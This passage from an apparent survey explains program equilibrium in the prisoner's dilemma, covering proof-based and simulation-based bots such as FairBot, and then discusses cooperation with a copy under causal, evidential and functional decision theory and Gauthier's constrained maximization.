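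### DupocBot and its mirror image

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it. Its text is the same as DupocBot's, but with C and D exchanged everywhere. When the search for a proof fails, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot seems more cooperative. It also never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other if their limit is large enough. The derivation is the same as for two DupocBots, with C and D swapped. Each program defects if there is a proof that it defects, so by the version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, such a proof exists. Oesterheld explains this by labeling the actions A and B. A program that outputs A if it can prove that the other program outputs A, and otherwise outputs B, will output A against a copy of itself. The proof doesn't use the payoffs,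 so the player has to make sure that A is cooperation.

The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A symmetry argument supports this conjecture. The programs are mirror images, so their outputs should be opposite, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates because nothing can exploit it. But this argument assumes that the proof system treats the two actions alike, which it might not. If, for example, it represents C as 0 and D as 1, a statement about C could have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about D. One program's search might then succeed while the other's failed.

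Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 for one specified proof system. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without stating which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
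2. If a program's search succeeds, the search by its mirror image therefore succeeds too. Replacing both programs with their mirror images reverses both outputs.
3. Replacing DupocBot and CupodBot with their mirror images gives the same two programs with their places exchanged. Their outputs against each other must therefore be opposite.
4. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, because DupocBot cannot be exploited. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

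This holds for every limit k if both programs have the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They do not claim the result for every proof system.

The table gives the row player's payoffs when the limit is large:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
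| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two CupodBots are not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to DupocBot and receive 5 instead of 1.

DupocBot defects against CupodBot, even though CupodBot cooperates with it, because no proof of that cooperation fits within DupocBot's limit. CupodBot cooperates because its own search fails, and proving that a search fails can require a longer proof than any the search would check.

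Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. It therefore finds no proof and defects, and every proof that it defects is longer than its limit.

Nobody knows in general how much longer such proofs must be, so some outcomes are unknown. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the other program's search fails. If DupocBot can prove this, then the proof system can also prove in about n symbols that it contains no proof of a contradiction of up to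 about n symbols. Whether the proof system can do that is an unsolved problem in logic.

### Simulation without an endless loop

Running the other program is a more direct way to find out what it does. But if both programs run each other and copy the output, neither finishes, because player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on. If the rules count programs that never finish as defecting, each player receives 1.

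FairBot avoids this loop because a proof can establish what a program will output without running it. Oesterheld proposed another solution, the ε-grounded FairBot, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its output.

When two such programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1 and contains 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and the chain exceeds 50 runs about 0.5% of the time. The last program in the chain outputs C. Each earlier program copies the output of the program it ran, so the first program also outputs C. The two programs therefore always cooperate with each other, even though ε is small.

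*Robust program equilibrium* compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit for tat's first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. But the players play the program game only once, and only the outputs of the two submitted programs affect their payoffs.

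### How small ε must be

Suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1's program cooperates with it with probability p. Player 2's program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise copies a run that cooperates with probability p. It therefore cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The random draws in the simulation are independent of those in the real run. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

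3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Substituting for q gives

U(p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

If p = 1, this is 3. The slope of U with respect to p is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)p, which equals 1 − 3ε at p = 1. Since the slope never rises as p increases, U is highest at p = 1 exactly when 1 − 3ε is not negative. Full cooperation is therefore a best reply exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

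The same threshold follows from a small deviation. Suppose player 1's program defects with a small probability d. Player 1 gains 2d because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 3. Player 2's program copies the defection with probability (1 − ε)d, which reduces player 1's payoff by about 3(1 − ε)d. The gain is no larger than the loss if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3.

If ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates five sixths of the time earns about 3.02, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. A program that always defects earns 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above one half, so comparing only full cooperation with full defection would give the wrong threshold. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives 2/3 for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting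 against a cooperator gains only 1 point.

Player 1 would profit from a program that cooperates when simulated and defects in the real run. Such a program is impossible because it would receive the same input both times, the text of the ε-grounded FairBot, and so could not distinguish the two runs. The text player 1 submits therefore fixes a single value of p, which the calculation uses for both the simulation and the real run.

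Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded version can be exploited, though only rarely. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε, so its player receives 1 − ε on average instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulations longer. With ε at 0.1, the player loses only 0.1 points on average, and the average chain has only 10 runs.

### Which outcomes simulation can support

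The ε-grounded FairBot looks back only one step and works less well with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the simulations can continue forever.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.05. Two numbers come before 0.05, so the program acts as if it were in the third round of a repeated game. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.05. For the second round, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.77. It then chooses an action based on both rounds.

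Each further simulation has fewer numbers before the first one below ε, so the process ends. A simulated program cannot detect how many numbers have been removed, if any. The same simulations recur many times, and if ε is below one half for at least two of the programs, the average running time is infinite. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite.

Simulation programs that share random numbers can support nearly all the outcomes in the folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs can support any average payoffs the players could reach with a shared coin, as long as each player receives more than their minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means any such payoffs above 1 for both players.

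Without shared random numbers, simulation supports fewer outcomes, because several programs may have to punish a deviation together but cannot coordinate on when to do so. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each receives 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, in which case everyone receives 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

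Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which each pirate receives 10, because the other two can limit any pirate to 9. But suppose the others submit the version of Cooper and colleagues' program without shared random numbers. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, using the same random number in all the simulations that any one program runs. Each of the other two programs then has an independent 1/4 chance of finding only cooperation in its simulations, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. If they respond to defection by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 receives 10.75 on average. Even their harshest response leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66, so cooperation among all three is not an equilibrium.

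Other simulation-based programs can support some outcomes that this one cannot. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, the simulation-based programs they define cannot support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Which outcomes these programs can support is still an open question.

The restriction disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. In such games, simulation without shared random numbers can support any average payoffs that independent lotteries produce, as long as each player gets more than their minimax value. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is such a game, but the version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium in that version,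 as the calculation for ε shows.

### Whether different kinds of program cooperate

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If each cooperated only with programs built in the same way, two players who both wanted a robust program could still defect because one relied on proofs and the other on simulation. Let G be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

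1. If G has a proof, FairBot cooperates, because of its instructions.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's output.
3. Together these give □G → G, and both steps are provable from the programs' texts. By Löb's theorem, G has a proof.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so both programs output C.

CIMCIC, another program in the note, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. This implication holds for the ε-grounded FairBot by step 2, so CIMCIC cooperates with it, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates in return. CIMCIC and FairBot also cooperate with each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε at most 1/3, any pairing of these three programs is an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 3 against any of them. CliqueBot can't reach mutual cooperation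 with any of the three, because it defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to defect against CooperateBot, is a partial exception. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot fails the second condition because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes that condition to require only that the other program defect against DefectBot with at least a given probability. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate when the required probability is 0.9, but not when it is 0.95.

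These results mostly ignore limits on proof length, which matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search fails. It can do this by adding the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but when proof length is limited, such a proof may be too long. Duclaux and colleagues find that under these limits, whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved problem about proofs of consistency.

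## Programs that deliberate, and cooperation with a copy

CliqueBot and FairBot follow fixed rules about the opposing program, and neither compares its own two outputs to see which would earn more. A player could also submit a program that does compare them, but it would have to work out what would follow from an output it will not produce, which is hard. The same difficulty arises in an older problem, the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The argument for program equilibrium is different from the argument for cooperating with a copy, though the two are easy to confuse because two CliqueBots are also exact copies.

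### A program that compares its own outputs

The simplest program of this kind is one that *Decision Theories* calls naive decision theory. It has access to its own text, the opposing text and the rules of the game, and it can search for proofs. It works in three steps:

1. For each possible output, assume that the program produces it and try to deduce the player's payoff.
2. If this succeeds for every output, produce the one with the highest payoff.
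3. If it fails for any output, play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means outputting D.

Against DefectBot, the program proves "if this program outputs C, its player receives 0" and "if this program outputs D, its player receives 1", so it outputs D. The third step seems to ensure that the outcome is never worse than an ordinary equilibrium.

The trouble comes from the word "if". In the program's logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. For example, "if 7 is even, then Paris is in Japan" is true. The program produces only one output, so "if the program outputs A, then its payoff is U" is true for every other output A, whatever U is. *Decision Theories* calls these statements spurious counterfactuals.

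Suppose a game for one player pays $1 if the program outputs a and $10 if it outputs b. The program should prove both of these facts and output b. But the following steps are also consistent:

1. The program proves that it outputs a.
2. It proves "if this program outputs a, its player receives $1".
3. By step 1, it does not output b. "If this program outputs b, its player receives $0" is therefore true, and the program proves it.
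4. Since $1 is more than $0, the program outputs a.

Every statement proved here is true, including the first, because step 4 makes it true. Yet the player receives $1 instead of $10.

Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, shows that a real proof can begin with step 1, even though that step may seem to assume what it should prove. Let S be the statement "if this program outputs b, its player receives $0", and suppose the program looks for a proof of S before it considers any other payoff for b. If S has a proof, the program finds it and outputs a. S is then true, because the program does not output b. This can be verified from the program's text, so ⊢ □S → S, and by Löb's theorem S has a proof. A program with this search order therefore always outputs a.

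Nobody would choose this search order, but an opponent might exploit a similar weakness. A comment on *Decision Theories* outlines an argument by Slepnev, also based on Löb's theorem, in which a program misleads the naive program by searching for the spurious proof.

In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps if the naive program deduces only the opposing program's output and takes the payoffs from the table. A program that defects can't exploit this version. Suppose the naive program cooperated with a program that defects. Anything the naive program had proved about outputting C would then be true, so C would have a payoff of 0. Every payoff for D in the table is at least 1, so the naive program would have output D, which contradicts the supposition.

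This version can still defect against a copy of itself. Identical programs with identical inputs produce the same output, so the program can prove "if I output C, the copy outputs C" and the same for D. It then compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates. But it might first prove that both programs output D. Then "if I output C, the copy outputs D" is also true, because the program does not output C. The program compares 0 with 1 and defects, and each player receives 1. The payoff of 0 is impossible, because identical programs with the same input would have to produce different outputs.

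Forbidding the program from proving statements about its own output does not help, because the same statement can be rewritten as a claim about numbers that encode the program, and no program can recognize every such rewriting. Searching for simple proofs first is not a complete solution either, since *Decision Theories* reports a proof that malicious code in the game can mislead even a program with a good method of inference.

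A commenter describes a more promising rule, under which the program immediately produces any output it proves it will not produce. In the game with $1 and $10, suppose the program could prove both that b would yield $0 and that b would yield $10. Together these imply that the program does not output b. The program would then output b, making that conclusion false. This cannot happen if the proof system proves only truths, so the program cannot prove both the spurious statement about $0 and the genuine one about $10.

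The player who submits the program can compare CliqueBot with DefectBot without this problem, by working out what each text would output and how the other program would respond. The value of run(p′, p₂) is definite whether or not anyone submits p′. But the naive program has only one text, which already determines its output, so one of the two outputs it considers is impossible.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

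*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a player who faces a perfect psychological twin. Both know that they reason the same way, and they choose in separate rooms without communicating. Neither submits a program or reads one. Should the player cooperate, given the payoffs of the base game?

The usual argument for defecting is that the twin's action does not depend causally on the player's, and D earns more than C against either action. The argument for cooperating is that twins who reason in the same way will reach the same conclusion. Either both cooperate and receive 3 each, or both defect and receive 1 each, so cooperation is better.

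In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter extended the second argument to players who are not copies, and called the idea superrationality. If the game is symmetric and every player is rational and knows that the others are too, then whatever reasoning convinces one of them should convince all of them, so each should choose as if everyone will act alike. This assumes that there is only one rational answer and that all the players find it. The argument for exact copies doesn't need this assumption, because copies reason in the same way even if they reason badly. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that this literature discusses cooperation with opponents other than exact copies only informally.

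Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 pointed out that playing the dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had introduced to philosophy in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take both a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

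Yudkowsky and Soares choose the payoffs of their twin dilemma so that the two problems have the same table:

| | Opaque box full, or twin cooperates | Opaque box empty, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box, or cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes, or defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes corresponds to defecting, since it adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The twin's action corresponds to the prediction. The player cannot affect either, but both very probably match the player's choice. The gain from defecting varies in the base game, but the two arguments are the same.

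### What causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options under uncertainty. Philosophers call whoever makes the choice an agent, which may be a person or a machine. Three theories disagree about how an agent should work out what to expect from each option:

- Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome on average, holding fixed everything that the act does not causally affect.
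- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It uses the probabilities an agent would have after learning that they had performed the act.
- Functional decision theory recommends the act that corresponds to the best output of the agent's decision function, the rule that turns the agent's beliefs and goals into a choice.

In the copy problem, a causal decision theorist assigns some probability p to the twin's cooperation and uses the same p for both acts, so defecting is better for every p, as in the base game. An evidential decision theorist uses a different probability for each act, because the player's own cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too. If the two actions match with probability m, cooperating yields 3m on average and defecting yields m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better if m is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

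The twin therefore does not have to be a perfect copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes cooperation as prudent against an opponent guaranteed to take the same action 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating would yield 2.7 on average and defecting 1.4.

Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating with a twin, but for a different reason. Both twins have the same decision function, so if it outputs C, both cooperate. The smoking lesion problem shows how this theory differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking is pleasant and does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Deciding to smoke would be evidence that the agent has the lesion, but refraining would not remove it.

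| | Twin dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Defect | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| **Evidential** | Cooperate | Take only the opaque box | Refrain |
| **Functional** | Cooperate | Take only the opaque box | Smoke |

The table gives the standard version of each theory. Some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that, properly applied, it recommends smoking too.

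*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an agent who follows functional decision theory defects when the opponent does not share its decision function, for instance because the opponent follows causal decision theory. The agent therefore differs from CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone.

Decision theorists disagree about which theory is right. Many think it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledges. They can accept that twins who cooperate end up richer and still think that each twin would have done better by defecting if the other's action had stayed the same.

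### Why program equilibrium does not depend on the copy argument

Two CliqueBots cooperate because each checks that the other's text is identical to its own. Neither infers that a program like itself will act as it does, so their program equilibrium is not a formal version of the copy argument, though it can look like one. Identical deterministic programs with the same input produce the same output, but that output need not be C, since two DefectBots are also identical and both defect.

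The players also don't need to reason about copies. A player who expects the other to submit CliqueBot does best by submitting it too, as causal decision theory recommends. The player treats the other's program as fixed, but the text of their own program is an input to it and so causally affects its output. The two players may have nothing in common. One could be a bank and the other a student, as long as each expects the other to submit CliqueBot.

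The argument for cooperating with a copy requires only that the two outputs be the same, not that anyone choose a program or that the programs read each other's code. If the computer gives both programs a blank page instead of each other's code, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium outcome of the program game, but the argument for cooperating with a copy is as strong as before, since the copies never read each other's code. Programs can also cooperate in equilibrium without being copies, as FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot do, even though they work in different ways.

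The match between two CliqueBots is also less secure than the match between twins, because the players submit their programs separately and either can end the match by submitting a different one. In the copy problem, the twins' actions match whichever action they choose.

The two kinds of reasoning can lead to different conclusions about the same choice. Suppose psychological twins play the program game and both submit CooperateBot, so each receives 3. A twin who follows functional decision theory has no reason to regret this, because if one had chosen DefectBot, the other would have too, and each would have received 1. But two CooperateBots are not a program equilibrium, because if only one player switches to DefectBot, that player receives 5.

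*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a third situation, in which someone writes a single algorithm that will play against a perfect copy of itself. The tournament in *Decision Theories* includes such matches, since it may contain extra copies of a programmer's entry. The programmer receives only the prizes won by the original. Because the same code determines both players' moves, a programmer who follows causal decision theory would also make the program cooperate with its copies, which earns the original 3 per match instead of 1.

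A person already facing a twin has no such control over the twin's reasoning, at least not causally, so the programmer's answer does not settle what that person should do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* therefore analyzes the choice of the players who design the policies. These players face an ordinary strategic situation, so the analysis avoids the philosophical dispute about what an agent should do when facing its copy.

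### Supposing that a function had a different output

Functional decision theory applies something like the programmer's reasoning to an agent who is already making the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, although neither affects the other. They say two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it.

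An agent following the theory imagines that its decision function has a different output, and that everything depending on this output changes too, including its own act, its twin's act and any accurate prediction of them. It holds everything else fixed. The lesion in the smoking problem does not compute or predict the agent's decision, so the agent imagines the same chance of cancer whether or not it smokes.

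A mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function outputs C, supposing that it outputs D is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no one has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory.

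The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, is less optimistic. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible. He gives three reasons:

- Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent's function does not recommend taking both boxes, then supposing that it does implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million.
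- The agent's probabilities may become incoherent. The agent is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, but arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.
- It is unclear what else to hold fixed. If the function outputs one thing in this problem and another in a different problem, does supposing a change in the first also change the second?

The first of these is the difficulty that defeats the naive program, which can prove any payoff for an output it does not produce. It also fits the view that all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true, or at least not false, which Williamson calls orthodox and defends in *Counterpossibles*. If "the twin would cooperate" and "the twin would defect" both follow from the same supposition, an agent cannot use that supposition to choose.

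Schwarz suggests a different supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses C in this problem". This is mathematically possible, since some possible agents choose C. He thinks the player should defect against a twin, although he grants that twins who cooperate fare better. He would rather build agents that follow causal decision theory and care about each other, but caring about each other changes their payoffs and therefore the game.

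Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that most agents do not need counterpossibles. "The winner might have been taller" can mean that the person who won might have grown taller, or that a taller person might have won. Similarly, "my decision algorithm might have had a different output" can mean that this function might have had a different output, which is impossible, or that I might have had a different algorithm, which is possible. The second meaning is enough to recommend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

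Kocurek argues that the impossible supposition matters only to an agent who is certain which function it uses and would remain certain even if that function had a different output. Few people know themselves that well, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might, and the naive program is an example. The reply therefore helps least when programs read their own source code.

For those agents, Kocurek proposes a way to keep the probabilities coherent. When the agent supposes something impossible, we can treat the supposition as changing what the agent's words mean, while the theorist's words keep their usual meaning. The laws of probability, stated in the theorist's language, then still hold. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved but leaves open how best to solve it. An agent would still need some way to decide which changes of meaning are reasonable.

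Two further accounts of functional decision theory are also incomplete on this point. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge that a full specification needs both an account of impossible suppositions and a notion of similarity. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the theory as a version of causal decision theory that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causes. Experiments can reveal physical causes, but no comparable method can reveal what would happen if a function had a different output.

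### Functional decision theory as a search over programs

A simpler reading avoids impossible suppositions by treating the theory as a search over programs. We write the situation as a program E, which takes a decision program p as input and returns the payoff. In the copy problem, E runs p twice, once for each twin, and looks up the payoff for the two outputs. E returns 3 if p cooperates and 1 if p defects, so the search selects a program that cooperates.

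In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, E runs p once for the prediction and once for the choice. The two runs must agree because they use the same program and the same input, so explaining the match requires no special kind of dependence.

On this reading, causal decision theory uses a different E, in which something overwrites one twin's output after p has run. That output no longer has to match the other twin's, so D is better. The two theories would then disagree about whether an agent's act can differ from what its program outputs. But Schwarz rejects this description of causal decision theory. He says that when we consider what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine that its decision function recommends taking one box, not that the agent acts against the function.

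The same notation covers the program game. If player 2 has submitted p₂, then E(p) = u₁(run(p, p₂), run(p₂, p)), and the search is for player 1's best reply to p₂. This fits a player who will submit whichever program the search selects, but it is less clear that it fits an agent who is already deciding.

If an agent carries out the search, its twin carries out the same search, and neither is running the candidate p that E is evaluating. To conclude that its twin would match its selection of a cooperative p, the agent has to suppose that the search ends by selecting p, even if it will in fact end differently. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection to a variant of their theory in which the agent imagines using other decision functions. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving like the candidate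 function.

The search also assumes that we know where p appears in E. This is obvious when the opponent is an exact copy, but if the opponent only resembles the player, someone must first decide which parts of the opponent's reasoning count as runs of p. That decision requires the notion of similarity that Levinstein and Soares find missing.

### Whether cooperating with a copy means choosing one's source code

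The search over programs encourages the idea that an agent choosing to cooperate with a copy is choosing its own source code. Since the same code produces both outputs, the reasoning goes, an agent that determines both must also determine the code.

An agent runs its code but does not choose it. Suppose a program compares the payoffs 3 and 1 and then cooperates with its copy. The program's text existed before the comparison, and the comparison is a step in that text. Its result is an output and leaves the text unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction when they write that having no say in one's decision procedure is quite different from having no say in one's action.

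Cooperation with a copy rules out every program that would have defected, but many programs remain. CooperateBot, CliqueBot and FairBot all cooperate with their own copies, yet against DefectBot the first earns 0 and the other two earn 1. A player in the program game has to choose among these programs, and the decision to cooperate with a copy does not determine which one to submit.

Whether a program chooses its output, given that its text determines that output, depends on what "choose" means. If choosing means comparing options and acting on the result, the program that compares 3 with 1 makes a choice, but CliqueBot does not. If it means that the same text with the same input could have produced a different output, no deterministic program ever makes a choice. Under either meaning, the program's output is not a choice of text, because only the player can edit the program or submit another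 one in the program game.

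## Choosing a disposition and choosing an act

A program's output doesn't change its text, so a player who wants a different output has to submit a different program. With people, choosing a disposition is harder to separate from choosing an act, because the same person develops a disposition, such as a readiness to keep promises, and later decides whether to act on it. Sometimes a person benefits from having a disposition but not from acting on it, and philosophers disagree about what a rational person would then do.

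David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives the best-known argument for acting on the disposition. It defends morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. Economists usually identify rationality with pursuing that interest, so it is hard to see how a constraint on it could be rational.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximizer always performs the act with the highest expected payoff, and therefore defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against straightforward ones. The argument has four premises:

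1. Other people can tell, at least fairly well, what a person is disposed to do.
2. Constrained maximizers can therefore cooperate with one another without being easy to exploit, and they do better than straightforward maximizers.
3. So it is rational to acquire the constrained maximizer's disposition.
4. An act that expresses a rational disposition is itself rational.

It follows that cooperating with another constrained maximizer is rational, even though defecting would earn more.

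Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, writes the choice between the two dispositions as a game. With the payoffs of the base game, and dispositions that everyone can see, the table is:

| | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

CliqueBot and DefectBot get the same payoff when they play each other. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) explains that constrained maximizers benefit from their disposition through the opportunities they get, not through the choices they make. Other people let them into arrangements that would be closed to a straightforward maximizer.

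### Whether other people can tell

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the first premise, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He accuses the economist Robert Frank of the same fallacy for arguing that people reveal their dispositions through signs such as involuntary facial expressions. Binmore notes that Darwin had already considered and rejected this idea, and that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit.

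Successful deceit shows that people are not transparent. But Gauthier needs them only to be translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not infallibly. We can work out how accurate these judgments must be for the base game's payoffs. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other with probability a, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow constrained maximizer with probability b, and then cooperates and gets 0 while the other gets 5. The average payoffs are:

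- constrained maximizer: r(1 + 2a) + (1 − r)(1 − b)
- straightforward maximizer: r(1 + 4b) + (1 − r)

The constrained maximizer does better if r(2a − 3b) is greater than b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, constrained maximizers must make up more than a fifth of the population. If b is 0.4, no share is large enough, because a must be more than twice b. The premise depends on how often people detect deceit, so the newspaper stories of successful deceivers don't refute it.

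Wärneryd also gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would do better than anyone else and would spread, so the beard would stop being a reliable sign. But he also mentions evidence that people find it hard to lie without giving themselves away through facial expressions they can't control.

Capraro and Halpern (2014) use translucency to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In their model, a player may believe that the other player would detect a decision to defect, for example by sensing guilt. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate, but thinks that with probability v the other would notice a planned defection and defect too. Cooperating is then better if v is above one half, as with the imperfect check for switched program texts. This belief could explain cooperation even if it is false. Gauthier's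 argument requires that others can actually detect the disposition, since otherwise it doesn't benefit the player who has it.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit raises a related objection, that appearing trustworthy while remaining self-interested would be even better than being trustworthy. Gauthier first replied that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up that claim and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the gains from getting away with insincerity. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if others would believe an insincere promise anyway. A clear conscience might be one, but he doubts this is enough for Gauthier's argument.

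### When everyone is choosing a disposition

Wärneryd also objects that the two-by-two table omits most of the possible dispositions, which is a problem even if dispositions are visible. Someone might cooperate with both types, or only with straightforward maximizers. Once we add these dispositions, we have to specify how the original two respond to them, which makes still more dispositions possible.

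No set of dispositions can contain every way of responding to its own members. For any set, we can define a disposition that responds to each member in the opposite way to how that member responds to itself. This disposition differs from each member in its response to that member, so it is not in the set.

The program game avoids this problem because not every response rule is a program that halts. A program could try to follow the new rule by running each opposing program on that program's own text and outputting the opposite action. But given its own text, it would have to output the opposite of its own output, so it would never halt.

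Wärneryd solves the problem for dispositions by making them only partly visible. In one of his games, players learn only which of two groups the other player's disposition belongs to. Players in the first group cooperate with each other, and players in the second defect against those in the first. Conditional cooperation is an equilibrium even though nobody can identify an exact copy of their own disposition, because it is enough to know whether the other player would cooperate with a cooperator. He thinks this describes observable commitments and delegation better than direct dealings between people.

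Constrained maximizers also need something definite to recognize in each other. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes this point to Richmond Campbell, who calls it the circularity problem. If each person is disposed to cooperate only if the other already is, neither has the disposition yet and nothing triggers cooperation. CliqueBot avoids this problem by comparing texts, and FairBot by finding a proof. A theory of human dispositions needs some counterpart to these procedures.

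Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, denies that constrained maximization is best for everyone, even if all are transparent. Gauthier asks which disposition is best for an individual, taking everyone else's as fixed. Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions are not independent of one's own. People's dispositions may develop in response to one another, whereas in the program game, changing one player's submission doesn't change the other's.

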